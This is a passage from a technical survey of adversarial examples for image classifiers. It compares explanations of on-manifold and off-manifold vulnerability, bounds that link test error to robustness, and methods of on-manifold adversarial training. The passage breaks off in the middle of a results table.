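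A more direct experiment gave a result that the model doesn't predict. Xiao and colleagues restricted a pixel attack on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network to either the 500 directions of highest variance or the 500 of lowest variance. The network's accuracy fell to 12% with the high-variance directions and 22% with the low-variance ones, compared with 5.27% under an unrestricted attack. If low-variance directions were the easiest way to fool the network, the low-variance attack should have lowered accuracy more.

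Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that on-manifold attacks are stronger. But natural images seem to vary in far fewer than 500 ways, and most combinations of 500 directions wouldn't look like a photograph. An attack can therefore stay within the high-variance directions and still leave the manifold. For an adversarially trained network, Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% when the attack could use 1,000 directions from one end of the variance ranking or the other, but the paper's text and conclusion are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which end.

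### Features that training learns slowly

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026), Haldar, Xing and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to incomplete training. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), illustrates the idea with a network that must tell birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. These remaining cases can be told apart by whether the animal has a beak.

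Haldar and colleagues call wing length an on-manifold feature because its variance is high, and the beak an off-manifold feature because its variance is low. This differs from the usual meaning of "off-manifold", since a photograph of a bird with a beak is on the data manifold.

Gradient descent learns the two features at different speeds. The loss curves more sharply with respect to the weights on high-variance features, so the step size must be small to avoid overshooting there. That step size is too small for the weights on low-variance features. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, Haldar and colleagues derive a bound on the number of steps needed to learn each feature. The bound is larger for low-variance features by the ratio of the two variances, so a feature with a tenth of the standard deviation takes about 100 times as long to learn.

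This matters only if the classes overlap in the high-variance features. If they do, the loss falls quickly to a level that depends on the amount of overlap, then falls much more slowly. The network may classify every training image correctly long before it has finished learning.

An invented example shows why such a network is fragile. Let x₁ be wing length, which is at least −1 for birds and at most 1 for insects, and let x₂ be 0.1 for birds and −0.1 for insects. The network classifies an animal as a bird when x₁ + wx₂ is positive, so it classifies every animal correctly for any w above 10. The bird at (−1, 0.1) is only 0.009 from the decision boundary when w = 11 and 0.09 from it when w = 100. Further training could therefore make the smallest successful attack ten times larger without changing the network's accuracy. At either value of w, that attack changes almost only x₂, which is consistent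 with the perpendicular perturbations that Stutz and colleagues measured.

In the 2024 version, Haldar and colleagues tested this by training networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on clean images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The loss was close to zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under a pixel attack kept rising. It rose faster with a second-order method, which estimates the curvature of the loss and takes longer steps where the loss is flat. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, networks trained with this method reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST. Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% for ordinary training on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of first-order training gave about 60% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

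These figures are surprisingly high, and the attack used to obtain them may be too weak. It follows the gradient of the loss, which can become too small to use when a network has trained for thousands of epochs and is extremely confident. The attack then fails even if adversarial examples exist nearby. Tests with attacks that don't depend on this gradient would show how much of the improvement is real.

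The improvement also disappeared in networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales signals inside the network. Stutz and colleagues' classifiers used batch normalization and were trained for only 20 epochs, so they should have been easy to attack if Haldar and colleagues' explanation is right.

### How much of image space does a class fill?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives more than 90% probability of belonging to that class. Most of these images don't resemble real data. If the set fills most of image space, any photograph will be close to the set for some wrong class.

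To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ along the eigenvectors,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

and equals the number of directions if the samples vary equally in all of them. The second method uses each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

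For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. The second method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. For an ImageNet network, the participation ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. In CLIP, the set for a string of gibberish was as large as the set for a meaningful description such as "a photo of a bedroom".

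Salvatore and colleagues use a simple geometric model to connect dimension with distance. If the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with D pixel values, the average squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For CIFAR-10, the first term is about 509 when d = 20 but only 2 when d = 3,060.

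They then compared 18 networks and found that those with higher accuracy under attack had sets that were lower-dimensional and farther from random images. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. Nearly all the samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognizable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

Salvatore and colleagues' comparison is not quite fair, because it sets the images a network would call a cat against natural photographs, which are only a small part of the images people would call a cat. People still recognize the cat when faint noise is added to a photograph, so their set also extends in every direction.

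The sampling method may also contribute to the result. The samples start as noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change to the noise is enough to make a network confident, its samples will still be almost pure noise and their dimension will be close to 3,072. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects the distance from noise to the set, so its correlation with vulnerability is weak evidence that high dimension causes vulnerability.

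*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) started from real images instead. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the smallest change that fooled the network, then the smallest perpendicular change that also fooled it, and so on for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance to a failure grew slowly and smoothly, and for an ordinarily trained network the changes were still hard to see in the fiftieth direction. This contradicts an early idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. If real images of a class vary in only about 20 ways, no more than about 20 of the 50 directions can lie along the manifold, so most of the changes must move the image off it.

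### Would on-manifold training stop ordinary attacks?

All these explanations suggest that on-manifold adversarial training should do little against ordinary attacks. Under the off-manifold hypothesis, it adds no examples in the region where those attacks succeed. In Xiao and colleagues' model, it prepares the network mainly for changes in high-variance directions. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, the network has to stop confidently classifying noise to resist these attacks, and training on realistic images doesn't directly produce that change.

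Haldar and colleagues' explanation suggests that on-manifold training could even make matters worse. They argue that ordinary adversarial training works because it surrounds each image with perturbed copies, which increases the variance of the low-variance features and speeds up learning. On-manifold training would mostly increase the variance of features that already vary a lot, leaving the low-variance features relatively harder to learn.

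Xiao and colleagues' training experiments fit these predictions. Their latent attacks used a VAE, and the table gives each network's accuracy in percent:

| Training | MNIST, pixel attack | MNIST, latent attack | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 3.92 | 10.74 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| Pixel attacks | 95.51 | 15.53 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| Latent attacks | 2.11 | 96.78 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
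| Both | 95.70 | 96.03 | 49.77 | 28.54 |

Training on latent attacks slightly lowered accuracy under pixel attacks on both datasets, which fits Haldar and colleagues' explanation, but the differences are too small to say much about the cause. The CIFAR-10 figures for latent attacks are less reliable because the VAE's images were blurry, and blur alone can cause mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues also tried adversarial training with pixel changes restricted to high- or low-variance directions. On CIFAR-10, using only the 100 highest-variance directions gave the best accuracy on clean images, 96.17%, but restricted training did not improve robustness to unrestricted attacks. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, training on the 3,000 lowest-variance directions gave 42.89% accuracy under attack, compared with 24.60% for unrestricted adversarial training. But the paper elsewhere reports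 43.92% for unrestricted training on CIFAR-100, so the apparent advantage may come from a weak baseline.

The explanations differ most on whether clean images alone can make a network robust. Under the off-manifold hypothesis, training longer on the same images gives the network no new information about inputs off the manifold. Haldar and colleagues expect longer training to help, because the network is still learning features the images already contain. If their long-trained networks also resist stronger attacks, the off-manifold hypothesis will need revising. If Salvatore and colleagues' explanation is correct, the sets of images these networks confidently assign to each class should then have unusually low dimension.

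## Is robustness on the manifold the same as generalization?

A classifier that fails on an on-manifold adversarial example has made an ordinary mistake, because the input could turn up in normal use. Stutz and colleagues concluded that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization, meaning accuracy on new data from the same source. In their experiments, the two improved together. But they can differ, because accuracy depends only on how common a classifier's mistakes are, and robustness depends on how close those mistakes are to other inputs. When data vary in many ways, mistakes can be too rare to appear in a test set of millions, yet lie near almost every input.

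### Attack success and test error

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples have a non-zero probability under the data distribution and are therefore "merely generalization errors". If so, a classifier that makes fewer errors on test images should be harder to fool with a latent search. To check this, they trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and plotted the success rate of the search against the test error. The success rate counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack, so its existing errors don't inflate the figure.

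On FONTS and EMNIST, attack success fell steadily as test error fell. The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the generator producing examples that were not close enough to the classifier's real mistakes. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, attack success also fell with test error, although most of the examples didn't look realistic. Stutz and colleagues plot these trends but don't report correlation coefficients.

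The trend also appeared with other network designs and attacks. The relationship was close to a straight line when the search limited the overall length of the change to the code instead of the change to each number in it, and curved with an attack by Carlini and Wagner. It was least clear for attacks made on one network and tried on another, because few of those succeeded.

Two results fit poorly with the explanation that the trend arises because the search finds real mistakes. If that were the reason, the trend should be weak where the search finds unrealistic images, but it persisted on CelebA, where the images were unrealistic. It also persisted when Stutz and colleagues used a single generator for all classes, even though some of the images had then changed class and the classifier may have labeled them correctly. More training data may instead make classifiers better at handling large,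 visible changes, whether or not the changed images are realistic. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because changing the amount of data changed both test error and attack success.

By contrast, the success rate of pixel attacks barely changed with test error, except for networks trained on such attacks, where more data lowered both. A ceiling effect may explain part of this. On one type of network, the pixel attack succeeded almost 100% of the time whatever the test error, so the success rate could not reveal any improvement in more accurate networks. On CelebA, however, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbations, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion.

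### The dispute over a trade-off

These results bear on a dispute about whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that accuracy on unaltered images fell as the attacks used in training grew stronger. They argued that this may be inevitable because robustness and accuracy are different goals, and they constructed a dataset on which no classifier can achieve both.

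In that dataset, one feature matches the label (+1 or −1) most of the time, and many others each carry a little information about it. Suppose the first feature is right 90% of the time, and 100 weak features average 0.2 when the label is +1 and −0.2 when it is −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak features gives the right label 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.4 can make the weak features of a +1 look like those of a typical −1, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is less accurate without an attack but much more robust. Its accuracy stays at 90% under the same attack, because a change of 0.4 can't turn a 1 into a −1.

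Stutz and colleagues object that this attack changes the true label. After the attack, the 100 features look like those of a −1. Even if the first feature still indicates +1, a typical input of this kind is about 330 times as likely to be a −1 as a +1. By their definition, a classifier that answers −1 is correct, so the input isn't an adversarial example. They acknowledge that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

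The objection is sound for the constructed dataset, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell in real networks. Stutz and colleagues suggest it fell because training on pixel attacks forces a network to learn noise patterns in addition to its actual task, which takes more data. On FONTS, networks trained this way matched the accuracy of normally trained ones when they had roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images. If they are right, more training data can overcome the trade-off.

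### Counting mistakes and measuring their distance

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary to a wrong answer. A test set measures only natural error. The success rate of a latent search measures something close to boundary error on the manifold, so it can differ from test error even if every example the search finds is a genuine mistake.

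A small calculation shows how much robustness on the manifold and generalization can differ. Suppose codes consist of ten independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and a search can change each number by up to 0.3. One classifier fails whenever the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of codes. The search can raise that number by only 0.3, so it succeeds on just 1.1% of the codes the classifier got right. Another classifier fails whenever the ten numbers add up to more than 7.36, which also happens for 1% of codes. The search can raise the sum by 3, so it succeeds on 7.5% of the codes this classifier got right. The two classifiers have the same test error, but the search succeeds more than six times as often against the second.

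The difference is larger still when the regions are scattered. Fawzi and colleagues compare a classifier that divides the latent space in half along a flat boundary with one that divides it into a checkerboard of cubes with sides of length 1. When each code has 100 numbers, a change of length 0.1 can alter the first classifier's answer for about 8% of codes and the second's for more than 99.99%.

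### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The clearest case of rare mistakes that lie close to most inputs comes from a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500-dimensional space and had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

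The researchers then searched for mistakes on the spheres themselves. They followed the gradient of the loss and, after each step, moved the point back to its original sphere so that its true label couldn't change. The search found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, so a typical point was much closer to a mistake than to any other point in a sample of that size. The search found no mistakes in experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions.

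A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary has the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network places a point on the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It is right about every point only if all the coefficients α lie between 0.59 and 1. At a random point on the inner sphere, each z² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient. If that average is 0.8, the network gets almost every point right, even if many coefficients are wrong, because the errors cancel. But if one coefficient is 1.1, a point lying entirely along that direction has a sum of 1.1, and the network gets it wrong.

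When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, well over half of its coefficients were outside the correct range, yet it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. With 50 million training points, it learned a perfect solution. They also started a network from a perfect solution and continued training it on the smaller dataset. Its average loss on new points fell further, but its worst-case performance declined enough that the search could find mistakes again after 1,000 steps.

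They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these spheres. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

Here n is the number of dimensions, Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. Doubling the limit requires reducing the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. At 1 in 10 million, the limit is still only 0.23.

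Gilmer and colleagues trained three network designs on different amounts of data, and the distances they measured came close to this limit. On the spheres, robustness on the manifold therefore follows from the error rate, as Stutz and colleagues would expect. But for the nearest mistake to be far away, the error rate has to be too low for ordinary testing to measure, so a perfect test score is no evidence of robustness.

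Real images follow the same rule less closely. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes by cutting pixel space along the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits and was 6.59 away on average. An ordinary network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its mistakes were only 1.3 away on average. A cut along a direction with little variation gave a set that contained only 0.01% of the digits but was 0.084 away on average. So for the same kind of data, one set of mistakes can be both rarer and closer than another. These distances allow movement off the manifold, so they don't directly test the claim about on-manifold robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, concludes that the sphere result alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

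### How close must the nearest mistake be?

A similar limit applies to any generator whose codes follow a normal distribution. It comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Fawzi and colleagues used to study robustness. If a set contains a share Φ(a) of all codes, then at least a share Φ(a + r) lies within a distance r of the set.

Suppose that 1% of codes produce images that the classifier gets wrong. These mistakes are farthest from the other codes when they all lie on one side of a flat boundary, for example where a code's first number exceeds 2.33. Even then, every code whose first number is positive, which is half of all codes, lies within 2.33 of a mistake. Under any arrangement, at least half of all codes lie within 2.33 of a mistake, and at least 99% lie within 4.65.

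The distance of 2.33 is the same for codes of any length, but its importance depends on how long a typical code is. In d dimensions, that length is about √d, or 3.2 for ten numbers and 22.6 for 512:

| Share of codes that are mistakes | Distance within which at least half of codes have a mistake | As a share of a typical 10-number code | As a share of a typical 512-number code |
|---|---|---|---|
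| 1% | 2.33 | 74% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 118% | 16% |
| 0.00001% | 5.20 | 164% | 23% |

The inequality guarantees little for a ten-number code like those of Stutz and colleagues, because the nearest mistake can still be almost as far from a typical code as that code is from the origin. With 512 numbers, a distance of 2.33 corresponds to changing each number by about 0.1. Making mistakes 100 times rarer raises the limit on the distance by only 60%. Low test error is therefore weaker evidence of robustness when the generator's codes contain many numbers.

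The inequality shows that mistakes exist, but an attack may not be able to find them. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes how much of the manifold lies within a given distance of failure from whether a particular attack can get there using the information available to it. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues on two datasets, attacks with direct access to the classifier succeeded at least 80% of the time, but success rates could drop to 10% or less for transferred attacks, which lacked that access, even though access does not affect where the mistakes are.

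### What Fawzi and colleagues measured

Fawzi and colleagues applied the inequality to in-distribution robustness, the distance from an image to the nearest point on the manifold that the classifier labels differently. If no class makes up more than half of the data, at least 83% of codes lie within a distance of 2 of a code that gets a different label. This holds even for a perfect classifier, which must change its answer wherever the true class changes. The result limits how stable a classifier's answers can be, but it doesn't show that the changes are mistakes. The calculation above avoids this problem because it starts from the classifier's mistakes.

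They also proved a link between in-distribution robustness and unconstrained robustness, which allows changes in any direction. For any classifier f, they constructed a new one that replaces each input with the nearest output of the generator and then applies f. The new classifier gives the same answers as f on everything the generator can produce, and its unconstrained robustness is at least half its in-distribution robustness.

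To prove this, let x be a generated image, x′ an altered version and x* the generator output closest to x′. Because x is a generator output, x* can't be farther from x′ than x is. The distance from x to x* is therefore at most twice the distance from x to x′. If the new classifier labels x′ differently from x, then f labels x* differently from x, so x* is at least the in-distribution distance away from x. The distance from x to x′ must then be at least half the in-distribution distance.

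In the earlier circle example, the nearest change of label from (1, 0) was 1.26 away along the circle but only 0.1 away off it. Moving each input to the nearest point on the circle before classifying it removes the label change 0.1 away. The theorem then guarantees that the nearest change of label is at least 0.63 away, and the actual distance is 0.98. The guarantee requires an exact search for the nearest output. It also applies only to the modified classifier, so it doesn't contradict the finding that more data made ordinary networks more robust to latent searches but not to pixel attacks.

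Fawzi and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness for several networks, using images from a GAN with 100-number codes. The last two columns give the distance within which a quarter of the images had a change of label, as a percentage of a typical image's length (the norm of its pixel values):

| Data | Network | Test error (%) | In-distribution distance (%) | Unconstrained distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
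| House numbers | LeNet | 11 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| House numbers | ResNet-101 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 5.5 | 0.48 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.9 | 0.59 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

On house numbers, the most accurate network made less than half as many errors as the least accurate one. Its in-distribution robustness was no better, but its unconstrained robustness was more than three times as high, which is the opposite of the pattern Stutz and colleagues found. On CIFAR-10, the network with by far the most errors was the most robust by both measures.

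The two sets of results are compatible, because Stutz and colleagues made their claim about a fixed network design and training method, while Fawzi and colleagues compared different ones. Fawzi and colleagues' measure also counts a change of label when the new label is correct. Still, the table gives reason not to use test error to decide which of two different networks is more robust on the manifold.

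### The gap between the limits and real classifiers

The theoretical limits for these networks were 36% of an image's length for house numbers and 10% for CIFAR-10, much higher than the measured distances. Zhang, Chen and colleagues investigated this gap in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020). They used generators that can produce images of a chosen class and applied the inequality to the mistakes within each class, so a legitimate change from one class to another no longer counts.

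To turn a distance between codes into a distance between images, they estimated L, the most that an image can change for each unit of change in its code. If a classifier gets a share r of a class wrong, the share of images within a pixel distance ε of a mistake is at least about

Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) + ε/L).

For jeeps made with the image generator BigGAN, L was about 14.5, so a pixel distance of 2 guarantees a reach of only 0.14 in the latent space. With an error rate of 15%, the formula implies that at least about 18% of images are misclassified or within that pixel distance of a misclassified one, only slightly more than the classifier already gets wrong.

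Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images with several methods for resisting attacks, then compared their accuracy under a pixel attack with the theoretical limit. The table gives the best classifier in each case, in percent:

| Generated images | Pixel distance | Best accuracy under attack | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 94.8 | 98.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 83.5 | 97.8 |
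| Handwritten digits | 3 | 58.9 | 97.2 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 68.5 | 83.5 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 2 | 49.1 | 81.8 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 3 | 27.8 | 80.0 |

The geometry of these generated images therefore doesn't explain why the classifiers fail so often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that claims that adversarial examples are inevitable don't apply to real image distributions, though their experiments used only generated images. Their estimates of L came from random samples and were probably too low. Higher values would raise the theoretical limits and widen the gap.

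They then searched for mistakes among the generator's outputs within the same pixel distances. In every setting, accuracy under this search was much higher than under the pixel attack and closer to the limit. Most of the failures that kept the classifiers below the limit were therefore off the manifold. However, the search can get stuck if it starts from a poor code. If it missed some mistakes, the classifiers are less robust on the manifold than they appear.

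These results concern small pixel distances, but a latent search may change an image much more. The limit on distances between codes doesn't depend on L. At 14.5 units of pixel distance per unit of code, a latent distance of 2.33 could move an image by as much as 34, more than ten times the largest distance that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their results are a strong reply to the claim that small visible changes must always be able to fool a classifier. They don't rule out misclassified on-manifold images that look quite different from the original but are close to it in the latent space.

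### An exact answer for linear classifiers

More recently, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) calculated the exact relationship between accuracy and robustness for linear classifiers in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. In their setup, the true label depends on a weighted sum of the features, and the classifier is trained to estimate the weights. An attack is "consistent" if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true weighted sum unchanged. In the basic version, the data fill the whole space, so no attack can leave the manifold.

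A consistent attack has to move at right angles to the true weights. It can exploit only the part of the classifier's weights that points in the wrong direction, so its strength depends on the angle θ between the learned and the true weights. For d independent, normally distributed features scaled so that a typical input has length 1, the share of inputs on which a consistent attack of length ε exists is

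2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1.

When the labels contain no noise, the test error also depends only on this angle and equals θ/π. Combining the two formulas gives the share of inputs that an attacker can exploit with a change one tenth as long as a typical input:

| Number of features | Test error 1% | Test error 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 25% |

Within each row, robustness improves as test error falls, as in the plots of Stutz and colleagues. Within each column, attacks succeed far more often at the same test error when there are more features, as with the spheres. In this model, more training data reduces both test error and vulnerability for a given number of features, but test error alone doesn't show how vulnerable the classifier is.

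Vilucchio and colleagues also calculated that as classifiers learn from more examples per feature, errors under consistent attacks fall faster than errors under unrestricted ones, because the learned weights move closer to the true ones. But with finite data, even the best possible method leaves some angle between the learned and true weights, so some consistent attacks always remain. Their formulas give a lower bound on the number of label-preserving attacks, because an attack can change the weighted sum without changing the label.

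In a second version of the model, the label depends on a latent code, and the classifier receives features computed from that code with noise added. Some features may contain only noise. If a classifier gives more weight to those features, changes to the code affect its answer less, and consistent latent attacks exist for fewer inputs. But the extra noise also raises the classifier's test error.

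## What does training on a generator's worst cases achieve?

On-manifold adversarial training uses latent search to find inputs that a classifier gets wrong, then trains the classifier on them. It can improve accuracy on ordinary data, especially when real images are scarce and the generator is good. It also makes latent search less successful. But it gives almost no protection against norm-bounded attacks unless the training includes those attacks.

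### The objective and the loop

Stutz and colleagues write the training objective as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) ],

where z is the code of the training image x and θ is the classifier's parameters. This is Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem with a new uncertainty set, which contains the images that the decoder can produce from codes near z. At each training step, the latent search described earlier turns a batch of training images into harder ones, which keep the labels of the originals. A gradient step then changes the classifier's weights to lower its loss on them.

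The decoder stays fixed throughout training. The search has to start again at every step because each update changes which images the classifier gets wrong. Training on random outputs of the same decoder would take much less compute, but rare images would appear only as often as the decoder happens to produce them. The search looks for hard images within the radius, however unlikely they are.

### Pairs of codes

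*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), first circulated in 2017, describes an earlier method that searches for two codes, z and z′, whose images are nearly the same but get very different answers from the classifier. The search doesn't start from training images, and neither image has to resemble any particular one. It needs no label because it only compares the classifier's two answers.

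Jalal and colleagues developed the pair search to attack defences that try to remove adversarial noise by replacing each input with the nearest generator output. The best-known of these is Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa published in 2018, claiming 96% accuracy on attacked digits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner soon reduced its accuracy to 55%.

Jalal and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN on a given test digit by fixing one side of the pair and searching for a code whose image was close to the digit but fooled the classifier. Because that image is a generator output, projecting it onto the generator's range leaves it almost unchanged. Defense-GAN's search can still return a slightly different image, so the attack averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies. The attack reduced accuracy to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues used, and to 5% with Defense-GAN's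 original settings.

The distance limit was 0.0051 "per pixel". Jalal and colleagues get this figure by dividing the length of the whole change by 784, so the change could have a length of up to 4.0, considerably more than the 1.5 and 2.5 they used to test their own defence.

### How far apart may a pair be?

A defence based on generated pairs has to allow for real images that the generator can't reproduce exactly. Jalal and colleagues assume that every real image lies within some distance η of the generator's range. This covering radius is a distance between images, unlike the latent radius η in the training objective above. If an attacker may change a real image x by at most ε to get x′, the triangle inequality limits how far apart the corresponding outputs can be:

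- Some output G(z) is within η of x.
- x′ is within ε of x, so it is within η + ε of G(z). The output closest to x′, G(z′), can't be farther from it than that.
- Going from G(z) to x, then to x′ and then to G(z′) covers a distance of at most η + ε + (η + ε) = 2η + 2ε.

The training objective therefore considers all pairs up to that distance apart:

min over θ of μ · max L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · average of L(f(x), y),

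where the maximum is over pairs with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε. The first term penalizes disagreement within the worst pair, the second penalizes mistakes on the training images, and μ sets the balance between them.

A poor generator makes this limit very loose. With ε = 1.5 and η = 1, the classifier should give similar answers to images up to 5 apart, more than three times the change the attacker can make. Jalal and colleagues warn that the classifier may then become too cautious and less robust on real images. The argument also doesn't cover any real image that lies farther than η from the generator's range.

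The argument also has a gap, because it covers only the classifier's answers on generator outputs. It therefore applies to a system that first projects every input onto the generator's range. A classifier that receives images directly can give the same answer for both outputs in every close pair and still change its answer just outside that range. Jalal and colleagues nevertheless say that protecting the generated pairs is enough to protect real images.

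Training cannot stop the classifier from ever giving two similar images different labels, because even a good classifier's answer has to change somewhere between a continuous generator's classes. Training can only make the classifier less confident there. This is roughly what happened when Jalal and colleagues trained a classifier of male and female faces. The share of sufficiently close pairs that got different labels only fell from 57% to 22%, but the average divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the two images fell from 2.47 to 0.08.

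### The gain on handwritten digits

For their main test, Jalal and colleagues combined the pair search with norm-bounded training. They started from an MNIST network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method against changes of length up to 1.5. They then repeated the following loop about ten times:

1. Search for 50 pairs, using the decoder of a VAE as the generator.
2. Take one gradient step that reduces the network's disagreement on those pairs.
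3. Run five more epochs of norm-bounded training.

The comparison included TRADES, a training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues based on their distinction between natural and boundary error. The table gives accuracy on MNIST test digits, in percent, under a norm-bounded attack:

| Largest change | Attack steps | Mądry and colleagues' method | TRADES | With pair search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
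| 1.5 | 40 | 89.93 | 91.88 | 96.26 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 89.87 | 91.82 | 96.25 |
| 2.5 | 40 | 76.09 | 69.59 | 95.21 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 75.90 | 68.86 | 95.16 |

The gain is surprisingly large for about 500 pairs and ten gradient steps. Jalal and colleagues suggest that training on the pairs pushes the network out of a solution that fits the training digits perfectly, so that further norm-bounded training can find a better one. If so, another disturbance might work equally well. Replacing the pairs with random changes to the weights would show whether the generator matters.

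The results for larger changes are also a reason for caution. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered the other networks' accuracy by at least 13 percentage points, but lowered this one's by only about one. The network may be that robust, or its gradients may have stopped being useful to the attack. The same doubt applies to Haldar and colleagues' long-trained networks. Running the same attack for 100 steps instead of 40 doesn't show which explanation is right.

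Jalal and colleagues found that using too many pairs could make the classifier overfit to flaws in the generated images and guess at random on real digits. They tried three, five and eight epochs of norm-bounded training between searches, and five worked best.

### More accurate classifiers from few images

Stutz and colleagues improved accuracy on unaltered images with on-manifold training, which follows from their view that on-manifold failures are ordinary mistakes. The benefit depended on how well they knew the manifold. On FONTS, whose generator they had built themselves, test error fell substantially, especially with few training images. The benefit remained on FONTS when they used a learned VAE-GAN instead. The gain was smaller but still clear on EMNIST, and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and the celebrity photographs, where the generators were worse.

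Stutz and colleagues recovered the gain on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST without a learned generator. They replaced the decoder with a formula T(x; t) that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the image x according to six numbers t, and searched for the values of t that raised the loss most. On FONTS, this is the same as on-manifold training, because only those six numbers vary among images of the same letter and typeface.

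Training on the worst-case transformations found by search improved accuracy more than applying the same kinds of transformations at random, even though both give the classifier the same information about how characters can vary. Choosing the worst cases therefore had a benefit of its own. The method only covers changes that someone can write down, and no shift or rotation turns a plain 7 into one with a crossbar. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes an intermediate approach and trains generative networks to learn a natural kind of variation from the data.

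### A version of ImageNet that fits its generator

When on-manifold training fails on photographs, the cause may be the method or a poor generator. To rule out a poor generator, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, changed the data to fit the generator. They selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes and trained StyleGAN on the training photographs. For every photograph, they then searched for the StyleGAN code whose image best matched it in appearance and pixel values. The images generated from these codes form OM-ImageNet (On-Manifold ImageNet), so every image in the dataset is exactly a StyleGAN output.

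Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on these images in several ways. Pixel attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255, and latent attacks could change each number in the code by up to 0.02. The attacks took at most five steps during training and 50 steps in the test. The table gives accuracy on the projected test images, in percent:

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
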